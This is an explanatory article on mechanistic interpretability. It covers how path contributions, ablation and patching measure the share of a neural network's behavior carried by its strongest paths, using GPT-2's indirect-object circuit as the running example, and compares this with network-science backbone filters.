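# How Much of a Neural Network's Behavior Its Strongest Computational Paths Explain

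## Networks as weighted graphs, and what it means to explain a behavior

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple units. Its designers choose how the units are arranged, and a training algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. No one writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover this procedure by finding the parts of a network that produce a given behavior and working out what each part computes.

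Researchers rarely describe a whole network. They usually keep a small set of strong connections, check that these alone still produce the behavior, and ignore the rest. This makes the explanation short enough to read but leaves most of the network unexplained. Anyone who wants to call a model safe needs to know what the unexplained part does, especially on unusual inputs, which barely affect an average.

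### Neurons and paths

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The function's output is the neuron's activation. One common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design each layer takes its inputs from the previous layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

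A feedforward network is a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) treats neurons as the nodes and weights as the edges. Signals run only forward, so no chain of edges returns to its starting point. This graph is the network's computational graph, and a path is a chain of edges from an input to an output.

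As a network gets deeper, its paths quickly outnumber its neurons and edges. One of the networks that Liu and colleagues study classifies handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 784 pixels, and it has three hidden layers of 128 neurons each and one output for each digit. A path to the output for "3" can start at any pixel and pass through any one neuron in each hidden layer, so there are 784 × 128³ such paths, or about 1.6 billion. The network has only about 134,000 edges. Each additional hidden layer of the same width multiplies the number of paths by 128, so with twelve hidden layers there are about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths to that output.

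Nobody can inspect that many paths. Most work on circuits rests on the hope that a few of them carry nearly all of the signal, so that the rest need not be inspected. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers propose as the explanation of one behavior. Network science, which studies graphs of every kind, has a related object called the backbone, which is the part of a weighted network left after a stated rule removes the weak or statistically unremarkable edges. The remainder is whatever a circuit or backbone leaves out.

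### The transformer and its shared channel

Modern language models use a design called the transformer, whose graph looks different. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The list has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards but still a common test case. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each token position.

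Two kinds of component add to this total. An attention head moves information between positions: at each token it computes how much weight to give to the token itself and to each earlier one (how strongly it "attends" to them), then combines information from those positions accordingly. An MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") is a small network of ordinary neurons that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP block. If *x* is the stream at the start of a layer, the layer's effect is

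*x*′ = *x* + (sum of the outputs of the 12 heads)
*x*″ = *x*′ + (output of the MLP block)

and *x*″ passes to the next layer. After the last layer, a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. A head in layer 9 therefore reads the output of a head in layer 2 directly, whether or not any component in between has acted on it. Multiplying the matrix by which one component writes to the stream with the matrix by which a later one reads from it gives what Elhage and colleagues call "virtual weights", which connect the two layers directly even if they are far apart.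 In the graph, an edge runs from each node to all downstream nodes (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*).

The graph is dense as a result. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, reports that the graph for GPT-2 small has 156 nodes (144 heads and 12 MLP blocks) and 32,491 edges. Each head has three separate inputs: the query and the key, which together set where it attends, and the value, which sets what it moves. Every earlier node therefore connects to a head by three edges. With the embedding as a starting node, the heads receive 31,320 edges, the MLP blocks 1,014 and the final output 157, which add up to the reported total. At each layer, a signal can skip the heads or enter one of 12 by one of three inputs, and can then skip or enter the MLP block. This gives 37 × 2 = 74 options per layer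 and 74¹², or about 2.7 × 10²², paths through the 12 layers, without distinguishing between token positions.

The output of a stripped-down transformer can be written as a sum of contributions from its end-to-end paths. Elhage and colleagues took a model with a single layer of attention heads and no MLP blocks, wrote it as a product of matrices, and multiplied the product out. The resulting sum has one term for the direct path from embedding to output and one for each head. The direct path can carry only statistics about pairs of neighboring words, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

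Full-size models do not decompose as cleanly. MLP blocks are nonlinear, attention weights depend on the input, and each component is preceded by layer normalization, a rescaling step that the analysis sets aside. A transformer is also harder to treat as a weighted graph. Each edge in the digit classifier has one fixed weight, but an edge in GPT-2 small carries a list of 768 numbers that changes with every prompt, so someone has to choose a rule for turning that list into a single strength. A score like this, which measures how much a node, edge or path contributed to an output, is called an attribution.

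The researcher also chooses how large a node should be, so "a small part of the network" can mean very different things. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) represented five models of two to four billion parameters as graphs in two ways. The graphs had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when they were single MLP neurons.

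### A running example

Much of the research on circuits studies one task in GPT-2 small, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John, who appears twice, is the subject. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated prompts like this from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3 percent of the time.

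The scores in question are logits, the raw numbers that a language model assigns to every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Adding the same amount to all logits changes nothing, so a single logit means little alone. The logit difference compares two of them:

logit difference = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The logit difference is positive when the model favors Mary. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 on IOI, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's mean probability is still only 49 percent, because the model also assigns probability to other words.

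Logit difference suits a network whose components contribute to the logits by addition. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by one point, which adds one point to the logit difference whatever the rest of the model does. The component's effect on probability varies with the starting probability. Raising a logit by two can add one percentage point or forty. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend logit difference, partly because it can detect components that push against the right answer. The weakness of logit difference is that it can rise merely because something has lowered the wrong name's logit.

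It is also blind to everything except the two names. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the complete outputs. If *P* is the full model's probability for each token and *Q* is the circuit's, then

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(token) × log [*P*(token) / *Q*(token)]

with the sum running over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose a model gives Mary 90 percent and John 10. A circuit that splits them evenly has a divergence of 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and one that reverses them has 1.76. KL divergence penalizes departures in either direction, so errors cannot cancel out. The price, as Heimersheim and Nanda note, is that it also registers a lot of variation that may have nothing to do with the task.

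### Removing and swapping signals

Measures like these become useful once researchers interfere with the network. Ablation means replacing a component's signal and observing what changes in the output. The usual forms of ablation differ in what they replace the signal with.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. It is simple, but zero is arbitrary, and later components may depend on the average signal they normally receive. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results and instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts. Their reference prompts had the same templates as IOI but three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. Averaging over these prompts removes information about which names occur and whether one repeats, but keeps what the prompts share, including the fact that a name belongs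 in a certain slot. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would have kept the information that a name repeats, since every IOI prompt contains a repeated name. Resample ablation substitutes the component's activation from one other prompt. The network really produces this signal, though it may carry information that favors a particular wrong answer.

The choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Under zero ablation, a circuit for IOI must include whatever makes the model predict a name rather than another kind of word, but under mean ablation with the three-name prompts, the mean activations already supply much of that information.

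Additivity also makes it possible to ablate a single edge. To cut the link from component X to component Y, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso subtract X's output from Y's input and add the output that X gives on another prompt. Every other component still receives X's original output.

Activation patching is the more controlled version of these experiments. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and a corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations, then runs it again on one prompt while replacing a chosen component's activation with the one saved from the other. If the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" changes a lot, that component carries information about the landmark. The method does not detect components that act the same on both prompts, such as those that make the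 model answer with a city.

The direction of the swap determines what it tests. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether a component is necessary for the behavior, while putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two components that feed a third. If the third needs both, noising either one breaks the behavior, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either one is enough, noising only one leaves the behavior intact, so a researcher who relies on noising will miss both.

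### The circuit of 26 heads

Wang and colleagues found their IOI circuit by working backward from the output. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's signal only along chosen routes. They first looked for heads with a direct effect on the logits, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on toward the input. They ended with 26 of the model's 144 heads:

| Group | Heads | Role |
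|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name repeats |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copied information to signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and steer the name movers away from "John" |
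| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over the copying when researchers ablate the name movers |

The three name movers and the four S-inhibition heads are the central parts of the circuit. The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) mainly pass on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. The negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this may be a hedge that limits the penalty for confident mistakes. The backups, the largest group, normally do little of the copying.

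Describing the circuit as 26 of 144 heads understates its size, because Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left all 12 MLP blocks running. When they ablated every MLP block after the first, the mean logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model now favored the wrong name on average. The behavior depends on these blocks, but the explanation does not cover what they do.

### The exact question

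To judge whether a circuit explains a behavior, we have to specify the task and the test. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the right answer to each, and a measure of success. Testing a circuit also requires a rule for ablating the rest of the network. For the IOI circuit, the prompts come from the 15 templates, the right answer is the indirect object, the measure is the mean logit difference, and the other heads are mean-ablated over three-name prompts. On this test, the circuit keeps 87 percent of the full model's mean logit difference. Because that figure is based on an average, it doesn't show how the circuit behaves on the few prompts where GPT-2 small itself prefers the wrong name.

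For a stated behavior, set of inputs, measure and ablation, what share of the full model's result survives when only the strongest paths remain, and on which inputs does it not survive?

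## Path strength: how it is measured and how concentrated it is

Keeping the strongest paths requires measuring the strength of each one. By the chain rule of calculus, the product of the derivatives along a path's edges measures how strongly the path passes on a tiny change. For example, if a small increase in neuron A raises neuron B by twice as much, and a small increase in B raises the output by three times as much, then A raises the output by six times as much through B. Liu and colleagues extend this product to large changes. Their scores for all the paths in a network add up exactly to the change in its output, a property called additive completeness.

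### From derivatives to contributions

A path's contribution is measured against a baseline input *x*′ that represents the absence of a signal. For images of digits, the baseline is usually a black image. The goal is to explain the difference between the network's outputs on the actual input *x* and on the baseline, Δ*y* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

The derivation moves the input gradually from the baseline to its actual value along a straight line, *x*(α) = *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′), with α running from 0 to 1. The total change in the output is the sum of the small changes along the way:

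Δ*y* = ∫₀¹ (d*y*/dα) dα

At every point on the line, the output changes because the individual pixels change. Pixel *i* changes at the constant rate *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, so

d*y*/dα = Σᵢ (∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ) × (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)

A pixel affects the output only through the neurons of the first hidden layer, which act only through those of the next layer, and so on. Applying the chain rule at each layer turns ∂*y*/∂*x*ᵢ into a sum over all the paths that start at pixel *i*. Each term is the product of the derivatives along one path. Integrating the terms separately gives every path its own contribution:

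*C*(path) = ∫₀¹ (product of the derivatives along the path) × (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) dα

Every step is an equality, so the contributions of all the paths sum to Δ*y*.

However the paths are grouped, the groups' contributions add up to the same total. Adding up the paths that start at one pixel gives that pixel's score under Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method. Adding up the paths through one hidden neuron gives that neuron's contribution. The contributions of a layer's neurons, the edges between two layers and the individual paths can therefore be compared on one scale.

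Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already derived the formula from the chain rule in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They required, as a "conservation property", that the influences of the paths sum to the influence of the input. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition is mathematically equivalent. They extend it to arbitrary subnetworks and add an exact search for the strongest paths.

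The scores depend on the baseline, because a different baseline means a different change to explain. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters for the paths through one neuron of their digit classifier. When they replaced the black baseline with a gray image, a white image or the average digit, the lists of strongest paths generally overlapped by more than 80 percent.

### Strong paths that cancel

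A toy network from the same work shows what a score for a whole node can leave out. It has inputs *a* and *b*, a hidden unit *c* = *ab*, and the output *d* = *a* + *b* − *c*. With a baseline of zero, the input *a* = 1, *b* = 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

Along the line from the baseline, *a* equals α and *b* equals 2α. The direct path from *a* to *d* has a derivative of 1 throughout, so it contributes +1. On the path through *c*, the derivative of *c* with respect to *a* is *b*, or 2α, and the derivative of *d* with respect to *c* is −1. This path therefore contributes the integral of −2α from 0 to 1, which is −1. The same method gives +2 and −1 for the two paths from *b*, and the four contributions add up to the output of 1.

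If we used only the derivatives at the final input instead of integrating, each path through *c* would score −2 and the total would be −1, which has the wrong sign.

Node *a* scores zero because its two paths cancel, but it still affects the output. With *b* at 2, *a* lowers *d* from 2 to 1. If *b* were zero, *a* would raise *d* by 1. The score is the average of these two effects. A researcher who ranked nodes by score and set *a* to zero while *b* stayed at 2 would double the output.

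Trained networks contain similar cases. Liu and colleagues picked a neuron in the digit classifier that is often active but whose activity is a poor guide to its contribution. It responds to images of a 3 yet adds almost nothing to the logit for "3". The positive and negative totals over the 16,384 paths from this neuron to that logit are about as large as in cases where the same neuron strongly raises or lowers a logit, so its net effect is small because the paths cancel. Across the layer, some neurons with a small net effect have only weak paths, while others have strong paths that cancel.

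The amount of cancellation measured depends on how finely one divides the network. The gross contribution adds up the sizes of the positive and negative parts, while the net contribution lets them cancel. When Liu and colleagues counted paths instead of edges, the ratio of gross to net for neurons in the first hidden layer was roughly three times as large. They found nearly the same distribution in three networks trained from different random starting points.

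### Path patching

Path contribution describes the unaltered network. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to find the IOI circuit, is an interventional alternative. To measure a head's direct effect on a later node, they replaced the head's output with its output on another prompt and froze all other heads at their original values. They let the MLP blocks recompute, so a "direct" connection in that circuit may pass through several MLP blocks.

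Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized the method to any set of paths. Paths share nodes, so changing a node changes every path through it. The paper solves this by rewriting the network as a tree in which each path has its own copy of the input. The paths hypothesized to be important receive the real input, and the others receive a counterfactual one. If the output barely changes, the hypothesis passes.

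In the toy network, the copies turn the formula into *d* = *a*₁ + *b*₁ − *a*₂*b*₂. The effect of each path through *c* now depends on the other path's input. Setting only *a*₂ to zero raises the output from 1 to 3, so the path from *a* through *c* appears to have an effect of −2. If *b*₂ is already zero, the same path has no effect.

| Path | Contribution | Effect if only this path is patched | Effect if all other paths are patched |
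|---|---|---|---|
| *a* → *d* | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| *a* → *c* → *d* | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| *b* → *c* → *d* | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| *b* → *d* | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Sum | +1 | −1 | +3 |

Only the contributions sum to the actual output. In this network, each path's contribution also equals its Shapley value, which is its patching effect averaged over all combinations of the other paths. This equality isn't guaranteed in larger networks, but contributions and patching effects can still agree well. Liu and colleagues measured the patching effects of the 100 strongest paths through the digit classifier's nearly silent neuron in 3,001 combinations. The contributions followed those effects closely, and the gap between them was much smaller than the variation from one combination to another.

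Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test how much the standard account of induction explains. In that account, a model continues a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. In a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks, the paths in that account explained 28.2 percent of the effect of the two induction heads. Adding paths for longer matches and for a separate tendency to repeat earlier words raised the figure to 73.5 percent.

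Cancellation is a problem for this test too. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that a set of paths that roughly cancel on the tested inputs will count as unimportant, even if they would not cancel on other inputs. Suppose *b* is always 1 in the toy network's test data. Then *d* = *a* + 1 − *a* = 1 whatever *a* is, so patching both of *a*'s paths changes nothing and the test result supports discarding them. But an explanation that leaves them out fails once *b* takes a different value.

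### Finding the strongest paths without listing them all

Computing one path's contribution is easy, but finding the largest contributions among billions of paths requires an efficient search. For a single input and no integral, each contribution is a product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the strongest paths are the longest routes through a graph without loops, which fast methods can find. This approach doesn't work with the integral, because each contribution is then a sum of products taken at many points along the line.

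Liu and colleagues use a best-first branch and bound search that groups together all paths with the same prefix, such as one pixel followed by one neuron. Before the search starts, the algorithm works backward from the output to compute, for every neuron and every point on the line, the largest product that any continuation could have. It multiplies this by the prefix's own product at each point and adds the results to get an upper bound on the absolute contribution of every path in the group.

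The algorithm keeps the prefixes in a queue ordered by ceiling, highest first. It repeatedly removes the first prefix, extends it by one neuron in every possible way, and adds the longer prefixes to the queue with their own ceilings. A finished path enters the queue with its exact score. When it reaches the front, no unexamined path can have a higher score. For example, if a finished path has a score of 0.30 and the highest remaining ceiling is 0.20, the algorithm can report that path without extending any of the remaining prefixes. In a network with twelve hidden layers of 128 neurons, a prefix of one pixel and one neuron covers about 1.5 × 10²³ paths.

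On that network, the search found the 100,000 strongest of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ paths in 11 minutes on a laptop. Simpler searches have to list many more paths than requested to be sure of including the strongest ones. In the three-layer classifier, following the strongest edges layer by layer required listing about 100 times as many, and following the strongest neurons required about 10,000 times as many.

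The algorithm depends on tight ceilings for its speed and has no worst-case guarantee. Memory is a more immediate limit. The twelve-layer run peaked at 80 gigabytes, and at single-neuron resolution, one matrix of derivatives between two layers of GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes.

### How few paths cover the output

Evidence that some paths matter far more than others predates these methods. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image networks that have a residual stream, as transformers do. In a 110-layer network, most of the gradient that drives training came from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep.

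Liu and colleagues measured concentration in the digit classifier by asking how many of the top units together account for half of Δ*y*. The percentages fall steeply as the units get finer, but the counts they imply rise:

| Unit | Share needed for half of Δ*y* | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a layer | Close to 10% | 13 of 128 |
| Edges between two hidden layers | About 1% | 160 of 16,384 |
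| Paths | Under 0.1% | Up to 1.6 million of 1.6 billion |

Liu and colleagues conclude that computation is much sparser at the level of paths than at the level of neurons. This is right in percentage terms, but the absolute counts are a million paths and 13 neurons, and a person could only study the neurons one by one. A path-level explanation of this network would still need some way of grouping the paths.

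These shares are measured against the net change in the output, after positive and negative paths have canceled. Suppose the positive paths in a network total 10 and the negative ones −9, for an output of 1. A few paths that together contribute 0.5 account for half of the output but less than 3 percent of the gross activity of 19. The remaining paths are still highly active, so a modest disturbance to them can change the output substantially. An unusual input that weakened the negative paths by a tenth, for example, would raise the output from 1 to 1.9.

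The same researchers found substantial cancellation in a model of the mouse retina. The model is a small image network fitted to recordings from 36 ganglion cells, the neurons that carry signals from the eye to the brain. It has two hidden layers with 16 channels each, and each channel represents a cell type, so 16 × 16 = 256 paths lead to every ganglion cell. The gross activity of the paths was a median of 6.2 times the net output, with a range of 2.7 to 12.8 across cells. At the median, a set of paths that adds up to half of the net output could account for as little as 8 percent of the gross activity.

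The retina model also gives the most striking example of concentration. A cell's instantaneous receptive field maps how a slight change in brightness at each point in the scene would change the cell's firing at that moment. For one cell at one peak of firing, the sum of the maps for just three of the 256 paths had a correlation of 0.95 with the full receptive field. Three paths are few enough to study individually, but each already combines many neurons, and correlation compares the shapes of two maps, not their overall size. The model's predictions for this cell also had a correlation of only 0.57 with its recorded firing, so the paths that explain the model may explain the cell less well.

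Liu and colleagues also examined a vision transformer trained to classify photographs. They grouped its paths by whether they passed through an attention head or bypassed the heads along the residual stream in the first and fifth blocks. For paths that used a head in both blocks, positive and negative contributions largely cancelled in all four image classes they tried. The balance varied from image to image, and some patterns of contribution changed sign. However, the coverage figures for neurons, edges and paths come only from small MLPs trained on digits.

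### Path counts in language models

The closest language-model counterpart is Lu and colleagues' 2020 work on influence paths. They studied how an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward, chooses the verb form that agrees with the subject, such as "run" after "boys". They measured the strongest path as a share of all positive contributions, so that negative contributions canceling positive ones could not inflate the figure. When the verb came right after a singular subject, there were 16 paths, and the strongest accounted for 47 percent. In longer sentences with 41,561 paths, it accounted for 7 percent for singular subjects and 3 percent for plural ones. The same path was the strongest in every type of sentence.

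A 3 percent share is very large for one path among 41,561, but the other paths hold the remaining 97 percent. Lu and colleagues also kept only the strongest path from the subject and fixed the other signals at their averages. Accuracy on two types of longer sentence was then about 70 percent, compared with 87 and 96 percent for the full model and 50 percent for guessing. They take such results as evidence that the strongest path accounts for most of the model's ability to handle agreement. In this test, however, the path accounted for only around half of the model's advantage over guessing.

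Transformers have many more paths. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, applied the same kind of score to BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words. Treating attention heads as separate nodes, they counted at least 10¹¹ paths per sentence. For each word, a greedy search selected one strong path, though not necessarily the strongest. In grammar tasks, the selected paths made up fewer than two in a million of all paths but accounted for 14 to 21 percent of the influence of the words that favored the right answer. When BERT judged whether a text was positive or negative, they accounted for about 1 percent.

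Keeping only the nodes on those paths gave accuracies of 56 to 70 percent on subject-verb agreement, while the full model scored at least 96 percent. Accuracy returned to 96 percent or more when the researchers fixed only the sequence of word positions and left all heads between them running. The route through word positions was therefore sparse, but the computation along it was spread over many finer paths through the heads.

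Recent work on larger models also finds sparsity, but with looser definitions of a path. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) traced the routes information can take between token positions in models of up to four billion parameters. In a model with 28 layers, there are about 3 × 10²⁷ routes from a token 100 positions back. They used attention weights to score each token by its best route, then replaced tokens to see which affected the answer. The ranking by score and the ranking by effect on the answer had a correlation of 0.52 to 0.68. Scores that added up all the routes mostly reflected a token's position, because early tokens have more routes to the answer. One strong route is therefore a good guide to which tokens matter in information-lookup tasks. However, attention weights are never negative, so the method cannot detect cancellation between routes or measure what share of the output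 a route carries.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) counted the paths in a one-billion-parameter model that would on their own place the right answer among the model's top 100 tokens. It found on the order of a thousand or fewer per prompt token. But the search followed each attention head only to the token it attended to most, which itself excluded most of the alternative paths.

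The sum of separately measured effects can differ from their combined effect. In the same study, Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched an instruction's internal representation into two layers at once, and the model recovered more of the right answer than the layers' separate effects would predict. In the toy network, the combined effect is smaller than the sum, since *a* alone gives 1, *b* alone gives 2, and both together give 1. Additive completeness divides up the intact network's output but doesn't predict the output after someone removes part of the network.

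Language models also contain components that oppose each other. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides the heads involved in learning a task from prompt examples into "writers", which support the answer, and "cancellers", which suppress it. A large contribution can also be irrelevant to the task. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) found components that contribute the same amount whether or not the task is present in the prompt.

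The integral is also hard to apply to language models, because text has no obvious counterpart to a black image. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrating from an all-zero input made attributions worse. The line from zero to a real prompt passes through inputs unlike any text the model was trained on, and the scores were concentrated on the earliest tokens. None of these studies measures what share of a modern language model's neuron-level paths covers half of its output, or the size of the gross activity behind that output.

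## Backbone extraction: methods from network science for finding the strong part of a graph

After measuring the strength of every edge in a graph, a researcher still has to decide which edges to keep. Network scientists faced this problem in graphs of flights, trade and food webs long before anyone looked for circuits in language models. Their filters use different criteria for keeping an edge, and none was designed to find the edges that produce a particular output.

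### Why one cut-off fails

The simplest filter removes every edge below a fixed weight, but it works badly when weights span several orders of magnitude. Coscia and Neffke (2017), in *Network Backboning with Noisy Data*, study a network of countries in which an edge's weight is the number of business establishments in one country that report to a headquarters in the other. The median non-zero weight is 1.5, but the top 1 percent of weights exceed 50,000. A cut-off high enough to thin out the edges among the largest economies would leave many small countries with no edges.

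Strong edges also tend to sit next to other strong edges, so a global cut-off can remove whole regions. In *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009) examined 1,078 US airports and the 11,890 routes between them, weighting each route by its number of passengers in 2006. The busiest route, Atlanta–Orlando, carried about 1.3 million passengers. Small airports in Alaska cluster around local hubs, but a cut-off suited to traffic between big cities removes that pattern entirely.

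Neural networks can have the same problem. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which traces why language models fail on realistic benchmarks, prunes its graphs separately for each pair of layers to avoid mixing scores of different scales.

An older alternative to the cut-off is the maximum spanning tree, which connects all the nodes without loops and with the greatest possible total weight. *StructLens* (2026) uses such trees to summarize how a language model's internal representations relate the tokens of a text. But a tree is a poor model of a circuit. In the IOI circuit, the information that "John" appears twice reaches the S-inhibition heads by two routes, and a tree would have to cut one of them.

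### The disparity filter

Serrano and colleagues replaced the global cut-off with the disparity filter, a statistical test applied at each node. For a node with *k* edges, the filter divides each edge's weight by the node's total, so that the shares add up to 1. It then checks whether an edge's share *p* is larger than chance would produce. The shares produced by chance are modeled as the lengths of the *k* pieces of a stick of length 1 broken at *k* − 1 points chosen uniformly at random.

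Every piece has the same distribution of lengths, so it is enough to consider the leftmost one. It is longer than *p* only if all *k* − 1 breaks fall to the right of *p*. Each break does so with probability 1 − *p*, independently of the others. The probability that chance gives an edge a share of at least *p* is therefore

p-value = (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹

The filter tests each edge at both ends and keeps it if this value is below a chosen significance level α, such as 0.05, at either end. In a directed graph, one test compares the edge with its sender's other outputs, and the other compares it with its receiver's other inputs.

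Three cases show how the test behaves at a receiving node:

| Incoming edges | Share of the edge | p-value | Result at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.010 | Passes |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.00004 | Passes |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (all edges equal) | 0.37 | Every edge fails |

The edge in the second row carries only 1 percent of the node's input, ten times the average share. If the other 999 edges split the remaining 99 percent equally, they all fail the test, and the filter keeps 1 percent of the input. In the third row, the node loses all its input unless some of the edges pass the test at their senders.

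For a node with many edges, an edge passes the test if its share of the node's weight is more than about ln(1/α) times the average share, which is three times the average when α is 0.05. At that threshold, no more than about a third of a node's edges can pass, since the shares add up to 1. If a node's input is spread evenly, none of its edges pass, however important that input is. The filter measures how unevenly a node's weight is distributed, not how much of a behavior an edge accounts for.

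Uneven weights are a good guide in the networks the filter was designed for, because a few edges carry most of the weight at most nodes. With α at 0.05, the airport backbone keeps 17 percent of the routes, 83 percent of the passengers and 66 percent of the airports. In a food web from Florida Bay, the filter kept 16 percent of the links, 72 percent of the carbon flow and 97 percent of the nodes. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that the filter needs strongly uneven weights. They also prove that if weights are independent of one another and have a well-defined mean, the filter is roughly equivalent to a global cut-off at ln(1/α) times the mean weight.

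Even in ordinary networks, the filter can drop edges that a person would call essential. *Extracting Backbones in Weighted Modular Complex Networks* (Ghalmane, Cherifi and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a network of characters who appear together in *Les Misérables*, with α set to leave a backbone 30 percent of the original size. The filter removed Cosette and Marius but kept some secondary characters. It also removed the link between Jean Valjean and Inspector Javert, who pursues him through much of the novel. The filter is still in common use. For example, *The Selective Use of Physics Knowledge in Policy* (Lee and Yoon, 2026) used it to thin out a network of physics subfields that policy documents cite together.

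### Other ways to choose edges

Because one passing test is enough, the disparity filter tends to keep links to hubs. A small node may send most of its weight to a hub simply because everyone does. Coscia and Neffke's noise-corrected filter takes both ends into account by computing the weight we would expect from the two nodes' totals:

expected weight = (total sent by *i*) × (total received by *j*) / (total weight in the network)

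If *i* sends 100 units, *j* receives 50, and the whole network carries 1,000, the expected weight of the edge from *i* to *j* is 5. An actual weight of 10 is twice the expected weight. The filter rescales this ratio to treat unexpectedly strong and weak edges symmetrically, then estimates its standard deviation by treating the weight as a count of independent events. It keeps the edge if the weight exceeds the expectation by δ standard deviations. A δ of 1.64 corresponds roughly to a p-value of 0.05.

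Coscia and Neffke compared filters on six networks of countries. They kept the number of edges equal wherever a method allowed it, and measured how well factors such as distance and population explained the weights of the retained edges. The noise-corrected backbone gave a better fit than the full network in all six, while the disparity filter gave a worse fit in four. But attribution scores, unlike counts, have no natural unit. Multiplying every score by 100 would leave the ratios unchanged but shrink the estimated error about tenfold, so more edges would pass the noise-corrected filter.

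The high-salience skeleton selects edges by how often they appear in shortest routes through the network. Grady, Thiemann and Brockmann (2011), in *Robust classification of salient links in complex networks*, define the distance between two linked nodes as 1/weight. The shortest routes from each node to all the others form a tree, and an edge's salience is the share of these trees that contain it. In the ten networks they report, nearly all edges had a salience close to 0 or close to 1, so the exact cut-off hardly mattered. The skeleton contained 6.8 percent of the links in the air-traffic network and between 0.8 and 42 percent across all ten. Salience had no systematic relation to weight, since even a weak link can be a node's best connection to the rest of the network.

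Coscia's textbook, *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021), recommends the skeleton for networks in which paths are meaningful, but warns that it takes a lot of computation. Paths in a neural network are meaningful, but the skeleton's distance rule, 1/weight, doesn't suit them because distances add along a path while derivatives multiply. For example, a route with three edges of strength 0.5 is shorter by this rule than a route with a single edge of strength 0.15 (6 against 6.7), but it transmits less (0.125 against 0.15). Using the negative logarithm of the strength as the distance would fix this. The trees would also have to cover only routes that end at the answer, instead of routes between all pairs of nodes.

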